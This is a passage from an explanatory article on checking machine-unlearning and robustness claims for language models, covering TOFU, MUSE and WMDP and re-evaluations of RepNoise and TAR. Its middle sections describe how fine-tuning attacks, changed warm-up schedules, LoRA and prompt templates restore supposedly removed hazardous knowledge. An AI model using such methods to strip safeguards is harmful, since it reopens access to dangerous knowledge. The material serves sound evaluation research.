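# Replicating machine unlearning and robustness claims and testing them against simple baselines

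## What unlearning and robustness papers claim, and the ways to check them

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that some of its training data no longer affects its behavior. Robustness means that a model keeps behaving as its developers intended when someone attacks it, trains it further or gives it unfamiliar kinds of data. A typical paper in either field proposes a method, tests it on a standard benchmark and reports that it beats earlier methods. Other researchers have since rechecked many of these papers by rerunning the code, changing the test slightly, or comparing the new method with one that needs far less compute. Their findings are mixed, partly because the original papers make several kinds of claim, and a check that settles one kind may not test another.

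### Reasons for unlearning

A large language model produces text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), and it sometimes reproduces passages of its training data. Privacy law was the first motive for removing them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act establish a right to be forgotten, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) interprets that right as covering information in training samples. Copyright is another motive. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites lawsuits against OpenAI and GitHub, and uses the Harry Potter novels as a test case.

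The motive for unlearning closest to AI safety is removing hazardous knowledge. A model with detailed knowledge of virology might help someone troubleshoot a biological weapon. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but users find prompts that get around the refusals (jailbreaks). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning would be safer, because a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model doesn't have.

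Deleting the offending data and retraining a large model from scratch costs too much to do even once, let alone repeatedly. Lee and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks for deletion, and Bob, who asks 31 days later. The developer has 30 days to comply with each request, so it cannot wait and handle both together. Approximate unlearning is attractive because it adjusts the existing model for a small fraction of the cost.

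### Two goals under one name

The forget set, $D_f$, is the data whose influence unlearning should remove. The retain set, $D_r$, is the data on which the model should perform as before. In the simplest case, it is the rest of the training data. The retrained reference is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone, and it shows what perfect unlearning would look like.

One goal is to match this reference, the retrained model. Lee and colleagues write this as $m(f_{\text{unlearn}}, D) \approx m(f_{\text{retrain}}, D)$ for any measurement $m$ on any body of text $D$. The other goal is to prevent anyone with a given degree of access from getting the knowledge out of the model.

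Making information unavailable and matching a model that never trained on it are separate goals, and it is easy to meet one without the other. Suppose a hospital's model answers every question about a deleted patient with gibberish. The record is unavailable, but a model that had never seen it would have made an ordinary wrong guess, so an observer can tell from the gibberish that the patient was in the data. Now suppose a developer retrains a model without a hundred virology papers, and it still answers the virology questions because it learned the same facts from textbooks. The retrained model is itself the reference for the second goal, so it matches perfectly, but it still has the hazardous knowledge.

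A single method's scores can diverge just as sharply. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) scored eight methods on forgetting, privacy (closeness to the retrained reference under tests for training-set membership) and remaining usefulness. Gradient difference, one of the plainest methods, scored 0.97 out of 1 for forgetting, 0.79 for usefulness and about 0.003 for privacy. The same checkpoint ranked last of the eight on all three scores combined, but first when privacy was left out. The retrained reference scored only 0.31 for forgetting, so if the aim was to match it, 0.97 was far past the target.

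The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer distinction between behavioural suppression (the model stops saying something under ordinary prompting), attenuation of the internal representation, and true forgetting, defined as equivalence to the retrained reference. It argues that suppression is enough for copyright under standard conditions, personal data needs attenuation, and hazardous knowledge needs true forgetting. None of the method families it reviews achieves true forgetting. The ranking is useful, but its last step is open to the textbook objection above, because equivalence to a retrained model protects against misuse only if the forget set contained every source of the knowledge.

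### What four common methods do

$p_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model being changed assigns to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $p_0(y|x)$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to it. The loss on one example is $\ell_\theta = -\log p_\theta(y|x)$, which ordinary training lowers. Each method below minimises its own $\mathcal{L}$.

Gradient ascent turns training round and raises the loss on the forget set:

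$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\ell_\theta]$$

Gradient ascent keeps making the forget-set answers less likely, and its formula sets no limit on how far this goes. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. The forgetting score improves for a few steps and then falls, usefulness drops to zero, and the model produces gibberish.

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, with weights $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to balance the two:

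$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = -\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\ell_\theta] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\ell_\theta]$$

It pushes the model away from the forget set while pulling it back towards good performance on everything else.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is the method Zhang and colleagues proposed to prevent the collapse. They took a loss that developers use to train models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and kept only the rejected half:

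$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. NPO lowers the probability of forget-set answers relative to the original model, with a push that weakens as an answer becomes less likely. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r = p_\theta/p_0$. At the start $r = 1$, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods take the same step. The multiplier falls towards zero as $r$ does, but slowly. At the common setting $\beta = 0.1$, it is still 0.77 when an answer has become a hundred times less likely. It falls to 0.18 when the answer is ten billion times less likely, which is roughly what happens when every token of a 33-token answer becomes half as likely. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the multiplier approaches 1 for any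 fixed $r$, and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Researchers usually add the same retain-set term as in gradient difference.

RMU works on the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that pass between its layers. Let $\phi_\theta$ be the activations at a chosen layer, $\phi_0$ those of the original model, $u$ a random vector and $c$ a scaling constant. Averaging over token positions, the loss is

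$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\,\|\phi_\theta - c\,u\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\,\|\phi_\theta - \phi_0\|^2$$

RMU pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless point and keeps its activations on ordinary text where they were. An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li et al.) presented a different method, CUT, which took its direction from the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" some topic and "You are an expert at" it. The published version presents RMU instead.

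### Three benchmarks

Much of the evidence in this field comes from the benchmarks TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. *Position* (Thaker, Hu et al., 2024) reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% relied on separate forget and retain questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of them.

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 invented authors for *TOFU*, with 20 questions and answers on each. They fine-tuned a model on all 4,000 pairs, and the task is to remove what it learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, the model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data. Making a retrained reference therefore takes little compute, since it only requires fine-tuning the same base model on the remaining authors.

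The forgetting score is based on the truth ratio, which for each question divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one, after adjusting for length. A model that knows the answer gets a low ratio. A statistical test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with that in the reference model. The score, which Maini and colleagues call forget quality, is the test's p-value. A high p-value means the test did not detect a difference between the two models, which is weaker than showing that they are the same, particularly at the 1% forgetting level, where there are only two authors and 40 questions. A separate score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine scores on the retained authors, real authors and general facts.

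MUSE uses real text. Lee and colleagues took BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books, and scored models on six criteria. Verbatim memorization is the overlap between the model's continuation of a passage and the true one. Knowledge memorization is the overlap between its answers and the right answers to questions about the text. For privacy they run a membership inference attack, a test that tries to tell training data from unseen data by how well the model predicts it, and summarise its success as an AUC, where 0.5 is chance. They then compare with the retrained reference:

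$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}(f_{\text{unlearn}}) - \text{AUC}(f_{\text{retrain}})}{\text{AUC}(f_{\text{retrain}})}$$

The ideal privacy leakage score is zero. A large positive or negative score reveals the deletion, since a method can forget too much or too little. The other three criteria are performance on the retain set and how the method behaves as the forget set grows and under successive requests. Most of the eight methods Lee and colleagues tried reduced both kinds of memorization to some extent, but only one of the eight avoided severe privacy leakage.

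WMDP has no retrained reference. Its 3,668 four-choice questions (4,157 in the early version) cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and experts wrote them to be close to dangerous knowledge without containing it. Researchers take an existing model, unlearn on related scientific papers and code documents without using the questions, and then measure accuracy on the questions, hoping it falls to the 25% expected from guessing. They check general ability on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In the early version, CUT lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Despite the small overall drop on MMLU, Li and colleagues also reported large drops on the topics nearest to the target, virology and computer security.

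Most claims in this literature consist of two scores, each a little better than a named rival method's. A recent example is *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which reports that its method, UUE, gets lower WMDP accuracy than RMU on two small models, with slightly higher MMLU accuracy.

### Three kinds of robustness claim

Claims of robustness differ in what the attacker, or the world, is allowed to change.

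With adversarial inputs, the model stays fixed and an attacker chooses the input. Papers on image classifiers usually claim that no change to the image below a stated size alters the model's answer. Papers on language models usually claim that no prompt draws out the forbidden content, which is harder to test because nobody can list all prompts. What an attacker can do also depends on their access to the model. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, while a white-box attacker has the weights and can compute which changes to a prompt would help most.

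Li and colleagues tested CUT with GCG, a white-box attack that uses the model's gradients to search for text strings that trigger an answer. GCG succeeded against the original Yi-34B within 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced only gibberish after 2,500. The experiment, which they called qualitative, used one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. A more demanding test is an adaptive evaluation, in which the tester designs the attack knowing how the defence works.

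Tampering goes further, since the attacker changes the model's weights or activations. Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it, and tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives that. A claim of tamper resistance means little unless it specifies the attacker's budget, including the number of fine-tuning steps, the data and the learning rates. For unlearning, the usual check is a relearning test, which fine-tunes the model briefly to measure how fast the removed knowledge comes back.

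Some robustness papers study changes in the data, with no attacker involved. For example, one hospital trains a classifier on its own scans and another hospital uses it on theirs, or a model does well on average but badly on one group of patients. These papers claim that a training method keeps accuracy up on the new data or on the group where the model does worst. The natural baseline is ordinary training done carefully.

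Many unlearning papers don't specify which of these claims they make. Thaker and colleagues found that most don't state a threat model, a description of who the attacker is and what they can do. So for their own tests, they assumed the weakest threat model they thought reasonable, in which a well-meaning user asks ordinary questions about the topic.

### Three ways to check a claim

A reproduction means running a paper's original code on the same data with the same settings. It shows little more than whether the reported number comes out again. Even this requires care about versions, because the same name can refer to different methods or metrics. Dorna and colleagues note that NPO is formulated differently in the TOFU and MUSE code, and that their own "truth ratio" rises with knowledge, while that of Maini and colleagues falls.

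A re-evaluation keeps the method or the released checkpoint and changes the test in some reasonable way, such as by paraphrasing the questions, using another model, or running a stronger attack. A result can reproduce exactly and still fail a re-evaluation. People then tend to argue about whether the change was reasonable. For example, if a paper claims only to stop verbatim copying, getting an answer to a paraphrased question doesn't refute that claim.

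The remaining check is to compare the method with a simple baseline, to see how much of its score the method deserves credit for. A simple baseline is an older method, or one that takes little work, that any new method should beat under the same test. Examples are gradient difference and, for language models, instructing the model not to discuss the subject. The comparison is fair only if both sides get the same tuning budget, which is the number of hyperparameter settings tried before reporting the best. Researchers naturally spend longer tuning their own method, so Dorna and colleagues set a budget of 27 trials per method. However, the grids they list contain 27 combinations for NPO and 20 for gradient difference, which shows how hard it is to apply an equal budget strictly.

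### Four outcomes

Suppose a paper claims that its method reduces WMDP accuracy to chance, leaves general ability intact and withstands fine-tuning. A check of this claim has one of four outcomes.

1. The claim fails. Accuracy does not fall when others run the method, or a test within the scope of the claim brings the knowledge straight back.
2. A simpler method matches it. The effect is real, but gradient difference with the same tuning budget gets there too, so the paper has given no reason to prefer the new machinery.
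3. It holds only in a narrower setting, for instance on small models, or against fine-tuning at the learning rates the authors tried and not at others.
4. The conclusion is unchanged. The numbers may move a little, but the method still does what the paper claimed and still beats the cheap alternatives.

Each claim gets its own verdict, since a paper may contain several claims and some may hold up while others don't. "Matches" has to mean that the results differ by no more than repeated runs do, because otherwise a lucky random seed could determine the verdict. A failed rerun counts towards the first outcome only once the checkers have ruled out a mistake of their own, most simply by showing that their code gets the original number under the original conditions.

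## Running the published result again

A reproduction starts with the paper's own code and, if the claim is about a particular model, that model's saved weights (a checkpoint). Papers often come without code. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) collected 49 papers on unlearning in image classifiers, published between 2019 and 2024 at leading security, machine learning and computer vision venues. Of these, 57.1% came with code, 30.6% reported experiments but supplied no code, and 12.2% contained only theory.

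The survey also reports a figure of 50.0%, which is a share of the 28 papers with code, not of all 49. For each of the 28, Li and colleagues checked whether the README file covered how to set up the software, which commands to run and how to adjust the hyperparameters. Half of the files covered some of this, 42.9% covered all of it and 7.1% covered none. The introduction to *MUBox* describes the 50.0% as code with incomplete instructions or none, but by the paper's own breakdown that group would be 16 of the 28, or 57.1%. Only 12 of the 49 papers, about a quarter, had both code and full instructions, and those instructions did not always cover every experiment. Some of the code also needed more programming or debugging before it worked.

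Once the code runs, the checker first matches the original settings until the run reproduces the published number. The checker then restores any randomness that the original run left out, such as shuffling the training data, and repeats the run with several random seeds (the numbers that start the random-number generator). It makes sense to change other details only after these steps, preferably one at a time. Someone who changes the trainer, the data and the prompt together and gets a bad result can't tell which change caused it, or whether the original result could be reproduced at all.

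Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed example in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They re-examined RepNoise and TAR, two safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download. After releasing such a model, a developer cannot filter its inputs or outputs, so the protection has to be in the weights.

### How RepNoise and TAR work

Domenic Rosati and colleagues published RepNoise, short for representation noising, in 2024. Its purpose is to stop a chat model from answering harmful questions even after an attacker has fine-tuned it on harmful answers. As Qi and colleagues set it out, RepNoise minimises

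$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \mathcal{L}_{r} - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{f} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_\theta(x)\,|\,x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_r$ and $\mathcal{L}_f$ are the ordinary training losses on the retain set and on a forget set of harmful questions with answers, and $z_\theta(x)$ is the model's activations on a harmful example $x$. The first two terms are gradient difference. The third measures how far the activations are from random Gaussian noise, so lowering it makes them less informative about the harmful text. Rosati and colleagues reported that after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples the model still refused more than 90% of the harmful test questions. Their main tests used learning rates (the size of each training step) of $3\times10^{-5}$, $6\times10^{-5}$ and $8\times10^{-5}$, and they acknowledged that higher rates could break the defence.

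*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-stage method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The first stage installs an ordinary unlearning safeguard, which does not need to resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, this safeguard is Random Mapping, a close relative of RMU. Random Mapping pushes the model's activations on forget-set text towards random vectors while training the model normally on the retain set.

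The second stage rehearses attacks. In each step the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, measures a tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ on the attacked copy, and then adjusts the original weights $\theta$ so that the attack would achieve less. With $a$ for an attack drawn from a training collection $\mathcal{A}$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

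The retain loss adds a penalty for changing activations on harmless text to the normal language-modeling loss. The first term of the overall objective is computed after the simulated attack, so its exact gradient would have to pass through every step of that attack. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed shift, $a(\theta)=\theta+\delta$, and applying the gradient computed at the attacked weights directly to the original weights.

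For hazardous knowledge, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is the negative entropy of the attacked copy's predictions, so lowering it pushes the copy towards giving every possible next token the same probability. Tamirisa and colleagues compared this with the more obvious choice of raising the attacker's loss. The model then learned to make that loss very high for the first few steps, but it stayed low at later steps. With entropy, they reported, the defence held throughout the attack.

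Qi and colleagues quote an earlier version of the TAR paper that claimed resistance to fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps, tested against 28 "adversaries", each a particular fine-tuning recipe. The conference version claims resistance to hundreds of steps and counts 26 adversaries. In that version, unlearning with TAR lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on the WMDP biology questions from 70.5% to 28.1%, and accuracy averaged 35.2% after the attacks. With RMU, accuracy rose from 31.2% to 64.9% under the same attacks. TAR also lowered accuracy on the other subjects of the MMLU exam from 67.3% to 54.7%, which Tamirisa and colleagues report in the same table.

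### Getting the number back, then shuffling the data

For RepNoise, Qi and colleagues used the checkpoint that Rosati and colleagues had built from Llama-2-7B-Chat and released, with the same code, data, hyperparameters and harmfulness classifier. The original code did not shuffle the fine-tuning data and always chose the model's most likely next token, so the experiment contained no deliberate randomness. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published results this way, so a broken setup is unlikely to explain the later failures.

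They then switched shuffling on, changed nothing else, and ran each attack with five seeds. The published scores, which came from a single data order, fell inside the range of the five runs. But at the two higher learning rates, the most harmful run scored almost the same as the original Llama-2-7B-Chat without RepNoise, so the defence failed under some other data orders.

TAR's code was supposed to shuffle the data, but a standard library function that prepares data for several processors could put the examples back in sequence or replace the user's seed. Qi and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the data before passing it to that function. They reran three attacks from the original TAR evaluation, each 1,000 steps long at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. In the published results, two of these attacks left WMDP biology accuracy at about chance and the third raised it to roughly 45%.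 These numbers fell within the range over five seeds, but the range was again wide. Each attack brought accuracy above 60% in at least one run, compared with about 71% for the model before unlearning.

It is fair to judge a security claim by the best of five attacks, because the attacker can rerun the attack and keep whichever model works. If an attack succeeds one time in five, a single test run has an 80% chance of showing the defence holding, but an attacker who tries five times has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once ($1-0.8^5$). A defence that forces the attacker to repeat the attack does make them do more work, and the average over many runs reflects that extra work. The average of 35.2% and a best run above 60% can both be correct.

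The three attacks were a fair test of the claim as it stood when Qi and colleagues began, because they came from the original evaluation, whose claim extended to 5,000 steps. A reader could object that the reruns used 1,000 steps, while Tamirisa and colleagues mention 500 in the conference version as an example of a reasonable limit on the attacker.

### Changing the trainer and its settings

Rosati and colleagues had written their own fine-tuning program for the RepNoise attacks. Qi and colleagues next replaced it with the widely used one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and software. The attacks then succeeded more often and more consistently, and the model with RepNoise was as vulnerable as one with no defence.

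The replacement changed the loss and the evaluation as well as the trainer. The old code computed the loss on every token, including the question and the padding that brings examples to equal length, while the new code computed it only on the answers. The new evaluation sampled the model's output at random, whereas the old one took the most likely token each time. So the experiment shows that a competent standard attack defeats RepNoise, but not how much each change contributed to the difference.

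Reading the old code also revealed a fault in the data. About three quarters of the test questions (75.3%) were also in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. It is unclear which side this helped, because both the defence and the attacker had trained on the test questions. To check whether the overlap mattered, Qi and colleagues assembled 4,986 new attack examples and 699 test questions, with no overlap between the sets. The protected and unprotected models again showed no significant difference.

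For TAR, using the Hugging Face trainer also made the attacks more stable, as did a small change to the settings. One of the original attacks raised the learning rate gradually over the first 30 steps, called a warm-up, and then held it constant. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up to 100 steps and then lowered the rate along a cosine curve. The original attack's results varied widely from run to run, and it sometimes failed, but the new one consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

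They tried this change because their plots of the failed attacks showed the loss shooting up in the first few steps, where the gradients were extremely large and probably threw the weights far off course. A gentler start prevented the spike. This makes the new attack a modest example of an adaptive evaluation. The early spike also resembles the weakness that Tamirisa and colleagues had seen with the older loss, where the defence worked only at the beginning of the attack. Their entropy loss was meant to fix this, but it seems to have only partly done so on the released checkpoint.

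The original results already contained another breach. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest unchanged. An earlier version of the TAR paper reported that LoRA largely undid the safeguard, and Qi and colleagues confirmed this. However, LoRA accounted for only 2 of the 28 adversaries, and the main table showed the mean of all 28. If 26 attacks leave accuracy at 28% and two bring it to 65%, the mean is 30.6%, which looks like a strong defence even though an attacker would simply use LoRA. The list was also less varied than its length suggests, since 20 of the 28 adversaries used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same biology dataset with different settings.

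### Changing the prompt, and a second checkpoint

A chat model normally receives each question inside a template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. The standard WMDP test gives the model the question without the template and takes as its answer whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability as the next token. Qi and colleagues tried the biology questions with and without the template, and with and without the marker that normally opens any text. They scored answers the same way each time, and the percentages correct were as follows.

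| Model | Bare question | Template only | Opening marker only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no safeguard | 71.1 | 56.5 | 73.2 | 50.2 |
| First TAR checkpoint | 24.0 | 30.0 | 39.8 | 35.4 |
| Second TAR checkpoint | 28.1 | 25.1 | 24.3 | 25.1 |

Adding one marker at the start raised the first TAR checkpoint's score from chance to almost 40%. The template lowers the unprotected model's score, which shows that the scoring rule is part of the problem. Inside a template, the model tends to answer in sentences that don't begin with an answer letter. So Qi and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4o and human readers pick out the answer from the full response, and counted the response as wrong if no answer could be found. By this method, the first checkpoint scored above 45%. Much of the knowledge was still in the model, and ordinary prompting could reach it without any fine-tuning.

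In a notice dated 14 October 2024 in *Official Repository for "Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs"*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported that they had found data contamination in TAR's retain set. They released a second checkpoint and asked people to use it for evaluations. Qi and colleagues explain that the retain set had contained many examples about biology, so TAR had trained the model to keep some knowledge of the subject it was supposed to lose.

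Qi and colleagues tested the new checkpoint too, though it came out after they had finished testing the old one. It no longer responded to the change of prompt, as the last row of the table shows. At the TAR authors' request, they made it the default for their TAR results, so the five-seed attacks described above broke the corrected model and not just the contaminated one. Someone who had downloaded TAR a week earlier and didn't report the version could have published findings that were accurate for the old checkpoint but wrong for the new one.

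Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both safeguarded models on data that should not have taught them anything harmful. With RepNoise, 25 passes over 100 harmless examples restored most of the harmful answering. With TAR, training only on text from the retain set largely restored accuracy on the hazardous questions. The RepNoise result is clearer evidence that the safeguard hid what it was meant to remove. TAR's retain and forget texts came from the same collection, so related facts in the retain set might have helped, and this attack took nearly three times as much computation as the attacks that used the forget set.

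### Damage to the rest of the model

A safeguard can also score well because it has damaged the model. Qi and colleagues ran the TAR checkpoints on a wider set of benchmarks than the original evaluation used, and reported the better score from two prompt formats for each benchmark. Selected scores follow, in percent.

| Test | No safeguard | First TAR checkpoint | Second TAR checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
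| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The score on GSM8K, which requires a written solution, fell almost to zero, while the score on MMLU, which requires only a letter, fell by about ten points. When asked to solve a sum about selling duck eggs, the second checkpoint produced strings of unrelated word fragments. Measuring general ability only by multiple choice would miss most of this damage. The last two rows show another side effect: the model answered more harmful requests of other kinds. Qi and colleagues suspect that the new training overwrote part of the model's earlier training to refuse.

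Fluency on ordinary biology also declined. They wrote 100 harmless questions, such as what microbiology is, and measured how fluent the answers were by their perplexity, meaning how poorly another language model (GPT-2) predicted the text. Higher perplexity is worse. The average was 3.8 without a safeguard, 5.0 for the first checkpoint and 16.4 for the second. Removing the biology from the retain set had eliminated the sensitivity to prompts, but it had apparently also made the model incoherent about the whole subject.

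Qi and colleagues chose RepNoise and TAR because both papers defined a threat model clearly and set out conditions under which the defence would count as having failed, which many papers do not do. They described both defences as early efforts that further work might improve, and allowed that both may require more effort from an attacker in some cases. TAR did make some fine-tuning settings less effective. The version that Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) published at the ICLR conference has the same judgements and main results, but the benchmark table is now in an appendix.

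The published scores for RepNoise reproduce, but the claim of durability fails at learning rates that the original paper tested. The scores for TAR also fall within the range of the reruns, but an attacker can remove the safeguard within the stated number of steps, which contradicts the paper's worst-case claim. The narrower finding that TAR does better than RMU on average over a particular list of attacks could still be true.

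### One trained model is one sample

All of the repeated attacks started from a single released checkpoint, which is reasonable when the claim is about that checkpoint. But most claims in unlearning papers are about a method, which other people will apply to models they have trained themselves. Training one model, unlearning it ten times and reporting the spread measures only part of the uncertainty, because it leaves out the variation between training runs.

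*On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) separates the variance due to the training seed from the variance due to the unlearning seed. Let $Z$ be the score after training with one seed and unlearning with another. The variance of $Z$ is $T+U$, where $T$ is the variance across trained models of the score averaged over unlearning runs, and $U$ is the average variance between unlearning runs on the same trained model.

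Now suppose a researcher trains $I$ models and unlearns each one $J$ times. For one trained model, averaging the $J$ runs shrinks the unlearning part to $U/J$. It does nothing to $T$, because all $J$ runs share the same starting point. The average for that model therefore has variance $T+U/J$. Averaging over $I$ independently trained models divides the whole by $I$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{1}{I}\left(T+\frac{U}{J}\right) = \frac{T}{I}+\frac{U}{IJ}$$

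If the standard deviation is two percentage points between trained models and one between unlearning runs, then $T=0.0004$ and $U=0.0001$. With ten unlearning runs on one trained model, the variance is $0.0004+0.00001=0.00041$, and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.020. More runs on that model cannot bring the standard error below 0.020. Spreading the ten runs across ten trained models, one run each, reduces the variance to $0.00004+0.00001=0.00005$ and the standard error to about 0.007.

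The single-model design also makes the problem hard to detect. A researcher who sees only the ten runs on that model would estimate the standard error from their spread as $\sqrt{U/10}$, or about 0.003, which is less than a sixth of the true value. An advantage of one percentage point over a rival method would then look reliable, when it could easily be due to the choice of starting model. Starting both methods from the same trained model helps somewhat, because effects that are equal for both cancel out, but some models may suit one method better than the other. The problem is worse for a method with no randomness of its own, because repeated runs give identical results, so $U=0$ and the estimated standard error is zero.

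Training usually costs much more than unlearning, so one run per trained model is not always the best use of a fixed budget. Lanyon and colleagues derive the best number of unlearning runs per model, which is

$$J \approx \sqrt{\frac{U}{T}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{unlearn}}}}$$

rounded up, where the $c$ terms are the costs of one training run and one unlearning run. In the example, if training costs a hundred times as much as unlearning, this gives $\sqrt{0.25\times100}=5$.

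### How much training seeds matter in practice

To measure the two variances, Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 copies of a small image classifier, ResNet-18, for each of their settings and unlearned every copy ten times. The task was to forget one class from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures, or from CIFAR-20, which sorts the same pictures into 20 broader classes. They repeated this for five classes. The results below are for accuracy on the forgotten class, with variances in squared percentage points.

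For UNSIR, which uses specially built noise to damage what the model has learned about a class, the training seed contributed a variance of 38.6 and the unlearning seed 22.9. For Bad Teacher, which makes the model imitate an incompetent model on the forget set, the figures were 2.2 and 1.7. These are averages over classes, and for some methods the classes differed widely.

The pattern has exceptions. Random Labels gives the images to be forgotten wrong labels and trains on them along with the retain set. Its forget accuracy hardly varied when the task was to forget a whole class. When the target was a narrower class within one of the CIFAR-20 groups, the unlearning seed mattered far more than the training seed, with a variance of 43.4 against 7.2. The unlearning seed also mattered more for Bad Teacher on that task, with a variance of 12.0 against 7.6. So one unlearning run per model isn't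 always enough, despite the case for more training seeds. A pilot study with a few training seeds and a few unlearning seeds would show which contributes more variance.

A precise estimate can require more models than all but a few researchers will train. Lanyon and colleagues calculated that a 95% confidence interval one percentage point wide for forget accuracy on whole classes would take an average of 45 trained models for Bad Teacher and 736 for UNSIR. Researchers who train only ten can still report the wider interval they get and refrain from ranking methods whose intervals overlap heavily.

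The same project found a bug in the reference code for SSD, an unlearning method that shrinks the weights that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set. SSD should measure a weight's importance by squaring the gradient for each example and averaging the squares. The code instead averaged the gradients within each batch and then squared the average. If two examples have gradients of $+1$ and $-1$, the correct importance is 1, but the code gives 0 when they form a batch. The computed importance therefore depended on which examples shared a batch, so SSD's results changed with the unlearning seed even though the method was supposed to be deterministic.

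Correcting the code removed that variation but had mixed effects on SSD's results. The average variance in accuracy across training seeds fell from 120 to 93 for the retained classes, but rose from 0.1 to 455 (a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points) for the forgotten class. Lanyon and colleagues had kept the old hyperparameters and noted that the corrected version still needed proper tuning. A comparison that fixes a method's code without retuning it may therefore test the method at settings that only suited the faulty code.

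Fixing every random seed may not reproduce a training run exactly. Lanyon and colleagues seeded Python, its numerical libraries and the processes that load the data, but did not make the GPU add numbers in a fixed order. Several standard GPU operations vary the order of addition when computing gradients, and rounding then makes the results differ slightly. Two runs with the same seed can therefore produce slightly different models, so a small mismatch with a published number isn't by itself evidence of a mistake.

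In a smaller experiment with language models, Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU's invented authors with five training seeds, then unlearned 1% of the authors once from each resulting model. With gradient ascent, among other methods, some of the scores covered nearly the whole possible range. This is weaker evidence than the image results because one unlearning run per model cannot separate $T$ from $U$, and because with so few questions at the 1% level, TOFU's forget quality can vary a great deal even between models that forget equally well. But each fine-tuning run took only about ten minutes, so for TOFU at least, compute time is not a good reason to use a single trained model.

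## Simple baselines for unlearning in image classifiers

Small image classifiers are a good place to start comparing unlearning methods with simple baselines, because retraining them takes little compute and the retrained model's result is the right answer for each test. ResNet-18, the most common network in these studies, has about 11 million parameters, and training a smaller network on a small dataset can take seconds.

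The right accuracy on deleted images depends on what the developer deletes. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) removed a random tenth of the training images from CIFAR-100. The original ResNet-18 classified 98% of those images correctly, but only 56% of images it had never seen. The reference model, retrained without the deleted images, classified 55% of both groups correctly. A model that has unlearned correctly should therefore still classify about 55% of the deleted images correctly, because they are now like any other unseen images to it. If the developer deletes a whole class, the retrained model never learns that label, so the right accuracy is zero.

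### Five cheap methods

The simplest baseline is continued training, which many papers call fine-tuning. The developer starts from the original weights and trains for a few more passes on the retain set, leaving out the forget set. The method relies on the new updates gradually overwriting what the model memorised about the deleted images, since nothing in the training pushes the model away from them.

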